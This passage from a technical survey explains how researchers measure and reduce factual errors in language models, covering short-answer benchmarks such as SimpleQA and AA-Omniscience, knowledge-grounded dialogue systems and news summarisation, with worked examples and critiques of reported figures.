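### Short answers and their three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of splitting by using only questions with one short answer. Its benchmark (a fixed test that researchers run on many models) is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contains 4,326 closed-book questions. The question writers had to choose facts that do not change over time and word each question so that only one answer is possible, for example "which city" instead of "where". They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second person then answered it independently,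 and the question stayed in the benchmark only if that answer matched the writer's.

A language model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

- **Correct:** the response contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. "Wout Weghorst" is enough.
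- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too.
- **Not attempted:** the response does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it either. "I don't know the answer to that question" belongs here.

Under SimpleQA's rule about hedges, "I'm not sure, but I think it was van Dijk" and "It was van Dijk" get the same grade. The share of incorrect answers therefore measures factual error, but not how many of the errors were stated confidently.

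Wei and colleagues summarise the grades in two figures. Accuracy, which they call "overall correct", is the share of all questions answered correctly. Attempted accuracy, or "correct given attempted", is the share of correct answers among those graded correct or incorrect. They also report the harmonic mean of the two as an F-score.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found many faults in the question set. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all answers were dates. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions had sources that disagreed. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set in stages:

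| What they removed | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original SimpleQA) | 4,326 |
| Questions that shared a source page | 3,095 |
| Near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Excess questions on common topics and answer types | 1,218 |
| Questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| The easiest of the rest | 1,000 |

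Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, and the grader marked this incorrect because the reference was 8,282. They gave each number an acceptable range, in this case 8,199 to 8,365. On the 1,073 remaining questions, this change alone raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

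The new instructions also change how the grader treats responses that list several guesses. The grader judges the guess the response finally commits to, and grades the response "not attempted" if it commits to none, so a model cannot gain by naming every candidate. The wording of an incomplete answer can still affect its grade. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child is graded "not attempted".

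When choosing the hardest questions, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. The selection caused at least part of that drop, so the drop is not evidence that GPT-4o had benefited from bad questions in the old set.

The three grades remain in use, though their definitions vary. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks an incomplete answer as incorrect, while Wei and colleagues classify it as "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. So two papers that report "SimpleQA accuracy" may have applied somewhat different rules.

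### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 50% | A |
| Attempted accuracy (right ÷ questions answered) | 60% | 83% | B |
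| Harmonic mean of these two | 60% | 62.5% | B |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 | B |
| Wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% | B |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B scores higher on every other measure. B is only slightly ahead on the harmonic mean, while its score for right minus wrong is twice A's. An older measure, c@1, which *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) recommends for legal questions, credits each unanswered question at the model's overall rate of correct answers. A stays at 60%, and B gets 50% plus half of the 40% it left unanswered, or 70%.

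These figures are all correct, but they suit different users. Model A gives 10 more right answers than model B, but also 30 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the benefit of a right answer is more than three times the harm of a wrong one. Model A may well suit a quiz player, but a pharmacist should choose B.

Real models show this reversal too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on the same closed-book questions. The older model, o3, had higher accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of questions, compared with only 1.9% for o3, and had higher attempted accuracy, 64.3% to 58.2%.

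### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

The last row of the table above is how the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the benchmark behind it. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to give just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). "Partially correct" is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the question asked for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The two main measures are:

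Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, scaled to run from −100 to 100. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say no model came close to refusing every question.

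The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that the model failed to get right, so a rate of 64% does not mean that 64% of the model's answers are false. That reading can be far off, as two models from the paper show. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two if partially correct answers are ignored in the final column.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
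|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku had a lower hallucination rate than Grok, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. Its rate was low because it often abstained when it did not have the correct answer, which is valuable, but it also had the correct answer much less often. A reader therefore cannot take the hallucination rate as the chance that an answer is false.

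The rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10. It makes the same number of mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 50%.

The Decoder misstated the definition when it reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. It described the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which taken literally would be 100% for every model. The article is more accurate when it says that a high value points to overconfidence rather than ignorance, but "overconfidence" here means answering when the model should have abstained. The test asks for the answer alone, which leaves hardly any room for a hedge, so it does not measure how doubtful a model's wording is.

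Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page uses the same formula for the rate as before but now calls the index the Net Score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and a different grading model, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they have not got worse.

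### How recent test suites are built

No single test covers both faithfulness and factuality, so some developers now combine several. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Google, published the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of four tests.

- **Grounding:** the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request such as a summary, and may use only the document. One unsupported claim is enough to make the whole response inaccurate.
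- **Parametric:** the model answers 2,104 short closed-book questions. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five openly available models all failed on each question.
- **Search:** the model answers 1,884 questions with the help of a search engine, which is the same for all models. Many require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.
- **Multimodal:** the model answers about 1,500 questions about images. A response must cover the essential facts on a list written by people, and must contradict neither the list, the image nor common knowledge.

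The overall score is the average accuracy on the four tests. Cheng and colleagues say the separate results are more informative, and a model can do well with a supplied document but badly from memory. Because the overall score is based on accuracy, an abstention counts the same as a false answer. The researchers keep some of the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

The grounding test penalizes short, uninformative answers more directly than F1@K does. Asked what a report gives as the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a model could reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. That reply is faithful to the report, but the user learns almost nothing from it. Cheng and colleagues have judge models decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it does not.

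Bang and colleagues judge extrinsic hallucinations against a model's training data, so their benchmark, HalluLens, needs a reference that stays the same. Its long-answer test, LongWiki, therefore uses a fixed set of sources, while LongFact's checker searches the current web. If a fact has changed since a model's training ended, an out-of-date claim would fail under LongFact but could pass under LongWiki. Questions about invented things, such as the Storyhouse bookshop, need no reference because any description of them is wrong.

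### How reliable the graders are

Graders do well on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 of SimpleQA's graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. They describe this as an informal check. Their other check tested people and questions as well as the grader. A third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. On inspection:

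- 15 of the answers were right, and the grader had made a mistake.
- 13 were wrong because the person had misread a source or answered only part of the question.
- 28 revealed faults in the questions, such as reputable sources that gave different dates.

Wei and colleagues estimate from the last figure that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. The later clean-up by Haas and colleagues suggests that this estimate is too low. While checking for conflicting sources, they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. However, their standard was stricter, and they had already selected for questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones.

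Long responses are much harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges for the grounding test with human ratings of 320 responses. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that approved everything would have agreed about 79% of the time, because people rated that share of the responses as grounded, but it would never have caught an error. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

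Of the 68 responses that human raters judged ungrounded, GPT-5 flagged 46 and Gemini flagged 33. But GPT-5 flagged 115 responses in all and Gemini flagged 75, so the raters agreed with less than half of each model's flags. Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes, since checking long responses against long documents is harder than checking news summaries, where Rashkin and colleagues' annotators usually agreed with experts about attribution.

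The judges for images fall in between. When the judge reported a contradiction, people agreed 63% of the time, and the judge found 78% of the contradictions that people had marked.

Language models also tend to favour their own output, so the grounding test averages the scores of two judges from different companies. For the short closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they found that it ranked the models in the same order as a panel of three judges. A grader with a consistent bias can rank models correctly and still get every score wrong. In the grounding test's comparison with human ratings, GPT-5 flagged 36% of the responses and people flagged 21%. The published margins of error, about two points for most models, probably reflect the choice of questions and not this kind of grading bias.

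## Factual accuracy in dialogue systems

In a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation about Elvis Presley, one person asks which of his songs is the other's favourite. The other person names "Hound Dog" and adds that their grandfather heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, gave the same conversation to BART, which named a song the Beatles released in 1962 and misdated it: "I think my favorite is 'Love Me Do' which came out in 1999."

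This question differs from a trivia question, which stands alone and has one right answer. It depends on earlier turns, because the last message says only "his songs", and it asks for an opinion, which nobody can look up. A reply that gave only a title would be safe but dull, and developers want users to keep talking. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) points out that the informed speaker in Wizard of Wikipedia had to be both engaging and knowledgeable, but that the original study tested its systems only for engagingness.

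From 2018 to 2023, researchers studied these problems in networks far smaller than those behind today's assistants. The error rates they reported are out of date, but some of the faults they described have appeared again in tests from 2025 and 2026.

### Replies based on a passage

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018) presents a collection of 22,311 conversations, with 201,999 turns, between two people. One plays an apprentice who is curious about a topic, and the other plays the wizard. Whenever the apprentice sends a message, a search program shows the wizard the first paragraphs of the seven articles that best match the last two turns, and the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. The apprentice cannot see this text. The wizard selects one sentence from it, or the option "no sentence used", and writes a reply.

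Each wizard turn can serve as a training example. The input is the selected sentence and the conversation so far, and fine-tuning adjusts the network to raise

P(wizard's reply | conversation, selected sentence)

This formula does not require the reply to contain only information from the sentence. If the wizard mentioned a grandfather in Memphis, the network learns to produce similar details. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) notes that many wizards added small talk, opinions and general knowledge to the evidence they had selected.

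### Searching Wikipedia during a conversation

Earlier systems usually received the right passage or chose from a small set. In April 2021, Shuster and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, published systems that searched the whole of Wikipedia:

1. Before any conversation starts, a network converts each of 21 million passages into a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. Another network converts the conversation into a vector of the same length.
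3. The program multiplies the two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and retrieves the passages with the highest totals, usually five.
4. It joins each passage to the conversation, and a generator such as BART writes the reply.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the passages. RAG-Sequence works out whole replies for each passage separately and then weighs them. RAG-Token blends the passages at every token:

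P(next token) = sum over passages of P(passage | conversation) × P(next token | conversation, passage, reply so far)

Suppose the search returns a passage about the footballer Thierry Henry with a weight of 60%, and one about an older player with a weight of 40%. The reply so far is "He was born in". With Henry's passage, the generator gives 1977 a probability of 50%, because a place name could also follow. With the other passage, it gives 1931 a probability of 90%. When the two are combined by weight, 1977 gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and 1931 gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so the wrong year ends up more probable even though the search ranked the right passage first.

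Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) processes the passages separately but lets the generator draw on all of them at once. A version called FiD-RAG adds a search component already trained as part of a RAG system.

To measure whether a reply uses relevant knowledge, Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which counts the words that a reply shares with the sentence the human wizard selected:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the sentence)

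Suppose the wizard selected "Heartbreak Hotel came out in 1956", which has six words.

| Reply | Words | Shared | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love Heartbreak Hotel, which came out in 1956 | 9 | 6 | 80% |
| I love Heartbreak Hotel, which came out in 1965 | 9 | 5 | 67% |
| I love Hound Dog, another Elvis hit | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The score shows whether a reply draws on the selected sentence, but as with ROUGE, a wrong detail lowers it only slightly, and a true statement about another song gets no credit. On topics that also occur in the training data, BART scored 17.7 without a search, 26.0 with one, and 61.2 when it received the wizard's selected sentence. The wizards' replies scored only 35.9, so BART stayed much closer to that sentence than people did when it was given the sentence directly. Adding the search raised BART's word overlap with the wizards' replies, the more usual measure,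 only from 21.0 to 22.5.

The search works better when it uses the earlier turns. In the Elvis conversation, for example, the last message does not contain his name. RAG-Sequence had a Knowledge F1 of 23.3 when the query was only the last message, compared with 27.9 when it was the whole conversation. However, a long conversation can also make the search return results about a topic the speakers have left. The researchers therefore tried separate searches for the latest message and for everything before it, but the best of these versions scored 28.0, about the same as a single search with the whole conversation.

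Researchers from the same laboratory then judged 100 replies from each system on topics not covered in the training data. For each reply, they could see the wizard's reply, the sentence the wizard had selected, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the system's reply. A single reply could contain both correct and false information.

| System | Engaging | Some correct information | Some false information |
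|---|---|---|---|
| BART without search | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence, 5 passages | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 81.9% | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

The last column shows what Shuster and colleagues call hallucination, so they use the word for false content, not unsupported content. The rate fell from 68.2% to 7.9% with FiD-RAG and five passages, a drop of 60.3 percentage points, or 88% of the original rate. The paper's claim of a reduction of "over 60%" probably refers to percentage points. The judges came from the laboratory that built the systems, but bias could hardly explain so large a drop. The gap between 7.9% and 9.6% could easily be due to chance, because there were only 100 replies per system.

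Supplying more passages seems to have made things worse. With 25 instead of 5, FiD-RAG's rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%.

Shuster and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy does not seem to reduce conversational ability. Their figures support this conclusion less well than they support the drop in false content. All eight search-based systems they tested scored between 71.2% and 85.0% for engagingness, below plain BART, and the three most engaging had false content in about a fifth of their replies. The samples are small, but the most accurate systems seem to have been slightly less engaging.

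### Errors in the training conversations

A year later, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* whether the errors came from the data or the models. Two linguists compared each of 200 wizard replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training set with the sentence the wizard had been given. They then did the same for 200 replies from each of three systems that the researchers had fine-tuned on this dataset.

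| Category | Wizards | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the sentence does not support the reply | 19.7% | 66.0% | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| Partial hallucination: it supports only part of the reply | 42.3% | 15.2% | 28.9% | 5.0% |
| Entailment: it supports the whole reply | 24.1% | 11.7% | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| Uncooperative: it supports the reply, but the reply does not suit the conversation | 8.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 42.0% |

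The remaining replies were "generic", meaning they conveyed no facts. This category includes both "Sounds good" and "I'm not sure about that", so the scheme does not distinguish admissions of doubt from pleasantries.

The linguists found a full or partial hallucination in 62.0% of the wizards' replies. Crowd workers, who judged a larger sample of 4,000 replies, found one in 74.4%. The linguists found similar rates in two other collections, 66.5% in CMU-DoG, which is about films, and 63.9% in TopicalChat.

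Unlike Shuster and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it, and they include opinions and personal experiences. These figures therefore do not mean that most wizards got their facts wrong. About half of the hallucinations in the wizards' replies disclosed thoughts, feelings or experiences. A wizard's claim that a grandfather heard Elvis may well be true, but the same claim from a program is false because a program has no grandfather.

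GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, hallucinated fully or partly in 81.2% of its replies, 19.2 points more than the wizards. (The paper describes the 19.2 points as a rise in full hallucination, but full hallucination alone rose by 46.3 points.) DoHA, which builds on BART and processes the passage and the conversation separately, had a rate 6.5 points above the wizards', a gap that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

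CTRL applies the method from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* to GPT-2. Extra tokens in the input specify the desired style, and the researchers chose tokens for objective statements that the passage supports. CTRL's overall hallucination rate was only 36.0%, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative. Many of these copied large parts of the passage without adapting them to the conversation.

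All three systems learned from the same conversations, yet their rates ranged from 36.0% to 81.2%, so the data cannot be the only cause. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the random choice of tokens and patterns learned from internet text in pretraining, but did not test them separately.

For *FaithDial* (2022), editors rewrote the hallucinated and uncooperative replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, which made up 79.1% of the collection. Systems trained on the new version were far more faithful, according to both automatic measures and human judges, and relied less on copying. The improvement carried over to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without further training. This is good evidence that the original data had caused much of the hallucination, and the rewritten replies avoid CTRL's main drawback. However, the edited conversations also set an easier task, because the wizard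 is now an expert who answers questions from supplied knowledge and has little reason to bring up personal details.

### Finding and replacing wrong names

Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, left the training data alone and corrected replies after a system had generated them. They used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as [The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl]. In one conversation about Dahl, a version of GPT-2 replied, "He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man." H. G. Wells wrote both. Neural Path Hunter corrects such a reply as follows:

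1. A classifier, the "critic", marks names that the graph does not seem to support.
2. The program blanks out the marked names.
3. A language model uses the conversation and the rest of the reply to work out what would fit each blank.
4. The program scores the entries close to the conversation's subject in the graph and inserts the best one.

The corrected reply credited Dahl with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

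The researchers trained the critic on correct replies that they had corrupted, a method similar to the one FactCC used for summaries. In 60% of cases they replaced a name with another of the same type, and in 40% they reversed the two names in a statement. On 500 human-annotated replies, the critic found 61% of the hallucinations, and 83% of what it flagged was hallucinated.

Human judges then compared 200 flagged replies from each of three systems before and after correction. For GPT-2, correction reduced the share of replies with a hallucination from 97.5% to 56.5% and the fluency score from 92.5 to 88.5. The starting rate is high because the judges saw only replies that the critic had flagged. In a separate study of unselected replies, GPT-2 hallucinated in 21% of replies when it always chose the most probable token, and in 40% when it drew at random from the twenty most probable. The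 paper's headline figure, a 20.35% improvement in faithfulness, is the average gain across the three systems on an automatic question-answering check, with individual gains ranging from 9% to 34%.

More than half of the flagged replies therefore remained wrong. Replacing names also cannot correct some errors, such as the wrong verb in "Roald Dahl illustrated *The BFG*".

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, argue that the errors used to train the critic left out subtler mistakes, in which the wrong name closely resembles the right one. They divided errors into eight categories and built a dataset called FADE, with artificial examples of each, for training detectors.

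| Category | Where the wrong name comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Outside the relevant part of the graph, similar to the right name | C. S. Lewis |
| Extrinsic-hard | Outside it, same type but dissimilar | Usain Bolt |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Outside it, from a different preset type | Paris |
| Intrinsic-soft | Inside it, similar | Quentin Blake, who illustrated the book |
| Intrinsic-hard | Inside it, dissimilar | 1988, the year of publication |
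| Intrinsic-repetitive | Inside it, and already mentioned in the conversation | Danny DeVito, after a chat about his film of the book |
| History-corrupted (extrinsic or intrinsic) | An error in an earlier turn influenced the reply | C. S. Lewis, after an earlier turn had credited him |

In a check of GPT-2 replies, extrinsic-soft errors were the most common, at 9% to 16% depending on the decoding method. Readers are also least likely to notice these errors. History-corrupted errors occurred in only about 4% of replies in these short chats about films and books, but they have become more important as conversations with assistants have grown longer and more detailed.

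### Recent assistants in longer conversations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the assistant must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging program opens the source to check the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, its details are wrong, or it does not support the claim. In programming, a whole reply fails if it contains an invented package or function.

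| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are not comparable with those for BART or GPT-2, because the questions are deliberately hard and a true claim fails if its citation does not support it. The judging program is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-5.

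The old problem of replies going beyond their sources remained. On research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a missing or wrong reference to about 7% for Claude and 6% for GPT-5.2, but the cited source still failed to support the claim in 29.5% of cases for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a reply correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", a mistake that readers would miss if they checked only that the paper exists. Wei and colleagues had required answers that do not change.

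In tasks that required citing sources, the assistants' error rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. In programming tasks, error rates fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. The rise in citation errors does not by itself prove that earlier turns caused the later errors, since a follow-up question may be harder than the opening one.

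Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, controlled for this by asking the same question in two settings. Each of their 801 questions on finance, law and medicine appears once alone and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns, in which the model has answered all the earlier questions itself. Their factual F1 combines the share of the model's statements that a reference answer supports with the share of the reference answer's facts that the model covers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the score fell from 19.9 alone to 17.7 after a conversation. For the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, it fell from 22.9 to 22.1. (The scores are low partly because a true statement earns nothing if the reference answer omits it.)

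Most of the other models also lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues call the decline "pronounced", which seems too strong for a drop of less than one point. Their experiments on its cause are more informative. For 100 finance questions, they replaced the small model's earlier answers with correct ones written by people, and the model then did better than when it was given only the final question. They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well and altered the turn before them. A true but irrelevant statement did the least damage, an irrelevant false one did more, and a false statement on the same subject did the most. So the main problem was errors in the conversation, not its length. These are the same history-corrupted errors as in FADE, but they occurred in much more capable models.

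Searching at every turn largely removed the loss for Qwen-2.5-7B. At the end of a conversation, the model scored 41.0 when each search used only the current question and 37.8 when each search used the whole conversation, compared with 40.8 for a single question with a search. Shuster and colleagues had found in 2021 that searching with the whole conversation worked better. The results probably differ because the final questions in KnowMT-Bench make sense alone, while a phrase like "his songs" does not. An assistant gets messages of both kinds, so neither way of searching will suit all of them.

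Opinions still complicate the measurement of factual errors. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks the atomic claims in each turn against trusted sources and the earlier conversation, then sorts those that fail into subjective statements, contradictions, claims without evidence, and abstentions. Naming a favourite song or saying "I don't know" therefore need not count as a false claim. On four dialogue datasets, including FaithDial and FADE, the method detected hallucinations substantially better than FActScore. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has detectors find the earliest turn that contains an error, which helps to separate new mistakes from repeated ones.

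HalluHard and KnowMT-Bench cover professional subjects, and neither measures how engaging the replies are. They therefore cannot show whether more accurate assistants are still duller to talk to, or how often an assistant in a casual chat still invents personal details, such as a grandfather.

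## Factual accuracy in summarisation

A summariser receives its whole source as input, and its readers do not expect personal stories, so invented content is harder to justify in a summary than in a chatbot's reply. The news summarisers of 2018 to 2021 still added names, dates and places that were not in the articles. Much of this invented content came from their training examples.

### What the BBC's opening sentences taught

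*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) describes XSum, a dataset built from BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article's introductory sentence is the target summary, and the rest of the text is the source. In the paper's example, the introduction reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text begins, "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach". The reporter could write "the incident" because the introduction had just described it, so removing the introduction removes facts that the reporter had no reason to repeat.

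Narayan and colleagues found that about 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and Daily Mail. Some of these words are paraphrases, but many state new facts. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and found additions involving names and other entities in 35.9% of them and additions involving numbers or quantities in 18.2%.

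Ordinary training penalises a network by −ln(p) for each token of the reference summary, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If the reference contains a name that the article lacks, the penalty for that name is 0.7 if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and 6.9 if the network gave it 0.1%. The network can't work out the right name from the article, so it lowers its average penalty by giving some probability to every plausible name. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) attributes invented facts in summaries to this sensitivity to bad examples.

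Summarisation models can learn to add very specific details that the input does not contain. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, looked at summaries of medical reviews from the Cochrane database. Some of these summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the input does not mention, and models trained on them reproduced the phrase with wrong dates. In an example from *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022), the PEGASUS system added Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent, to a summary about the risks of evacuating Americans. The article does not mention him, but his name occurs near "Yemen" in other training articles.

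### Filtering the training data

Loss truncation is meant to remove training examples with unsupported reference summaries, without using a separate fact-checker. During training, the program keeps a running list of each example's loss, the penalty for the network's prediction errors, and ignores examples above a cutoff, such as the fifth with the highest loss. The method assumes that unsupported references have a higher loss than supported ones. Flores and Cohan found only a slight difference. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported entities and 0.043 for the others, so any cutoff discards many good examples and keeps many bad ones.

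They also tried deleting either the sentence that contained unsupported material or the whole example. The table shows the share of generated summaries with at least one date, number or name that is not in the source.

| Training data | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 76.9% | 68.1% |
| Loss truncation | 72.6% | 58.8% |
| Sentences with unsupported entities removed | 70.0% | 32.0% |
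| Whole examples removed | 69.3% | 66.7% |

On XSum, removing whole examples discarded 46% of the training set and gained less than eight points, while ROUGE-L fell only slightly, from 35.2 to 34.8. On CNN and Daily Mail, where a reference summary usually has several sentences, removing single sentences worked far better. It is unclear why removing whole examples helped so little there, since it takes out the same sentences.

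The XSum figures probably understate what filtering can do. Flores and Cohan started from a BART model already trained on the full XSum dataset, so training on the filtered data had to correct a learned tendency to hallucinate rather than prevent it. Their measure also counts true information as hallucinated if it isn't in the article.

Filtering can lower summary quality more than the XSum results suggest. On Cochrane, a variant of loss truncation that uses only the penalties for entities cut the rate of unsupported names from 69.3% to 20.6%, but ROUGE fell from 44.7 to 21.8. The score on a separate question-answering check of faithfulness also fell, from 0.546 to 0.446.

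Cao and colleagues split XSum into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, and trained models on different mixtures of the same total size. Models trained on noisier mixtures had higher ROUGE scores but produced fewer factual entities, so developers who tracked only ROUGE would have had little reason to filter the training data.

### Replacing names and numbers afterwards

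Chen and colleagues left the summariser alone and corrected its output, as Neural Path Hunter did for chatbot replies. Their replacements came from the article:

1. A program finds names and quantities in the summary that do not appear in the article.
2. It replaces each with items of the same type from the article, which gives a set of candidate summaries.
3. A classifier scores the candidates and the original, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one.

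The classifier was trained on XSum references whose entities all appear in the article, along with copies in which an entity had been swapped for another from the same article. In one case, BART's summary gave 2007 as the year Ban Ki-moon won a second term as UN Secretary-General, and the program corrected the date to 21 June 2011.

The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries. Two expert annotators compared 95 of these before and after:

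| | Faithful | Extrinsic error | Intrinsic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

The replacements removed most of the additions, but in over a quarter of the summaries they put something else from the article in the wrong place. One original summary said that Helmut Kohl had died at 87. This was true, but the article did not give his age, so the program replaced 87 with 39, a number from the article. Another summary mentioned three fugitives, which a reader could infer from the article, and the program changed the number to two.

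The net gain of 36 points is substantial for the summaries that changed, but it is only about five points across the whole test set because the method left most summaries unchanged. The new errors may also be harder to catch, since a reader who searches the article for "39" will find it.

### Rewarding summaries that the article entails

Reinforcement learning avoids the bad references by scoring the model's own summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, first trained T5, a pretrained network from Google, on XSum in the usual way. They then had it generate summaries and used an entailment classifier to judge each against its article. Added up over a whole summary, the reward is:

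(1 − α) × ln P(article entails summary) + α × ln(P_original ÷ P_current)

P_original and P_current are the probabilities the model assigns to this summary before reinforcement learning and at the current point in training. The second term discourages the model from moving too far from what it first learned, because otherwise it could get the reward by writing a few safe words.

Suppose α is 0.1. A summary that the classifier considers 90% likely to be entailed, and whose probability has increased tenfold, gets −0.33. One that is 10% likely to be entailed, and whose probability has not changed, gets −2.07. Training therefore favours the first summary even though its probability has changed.

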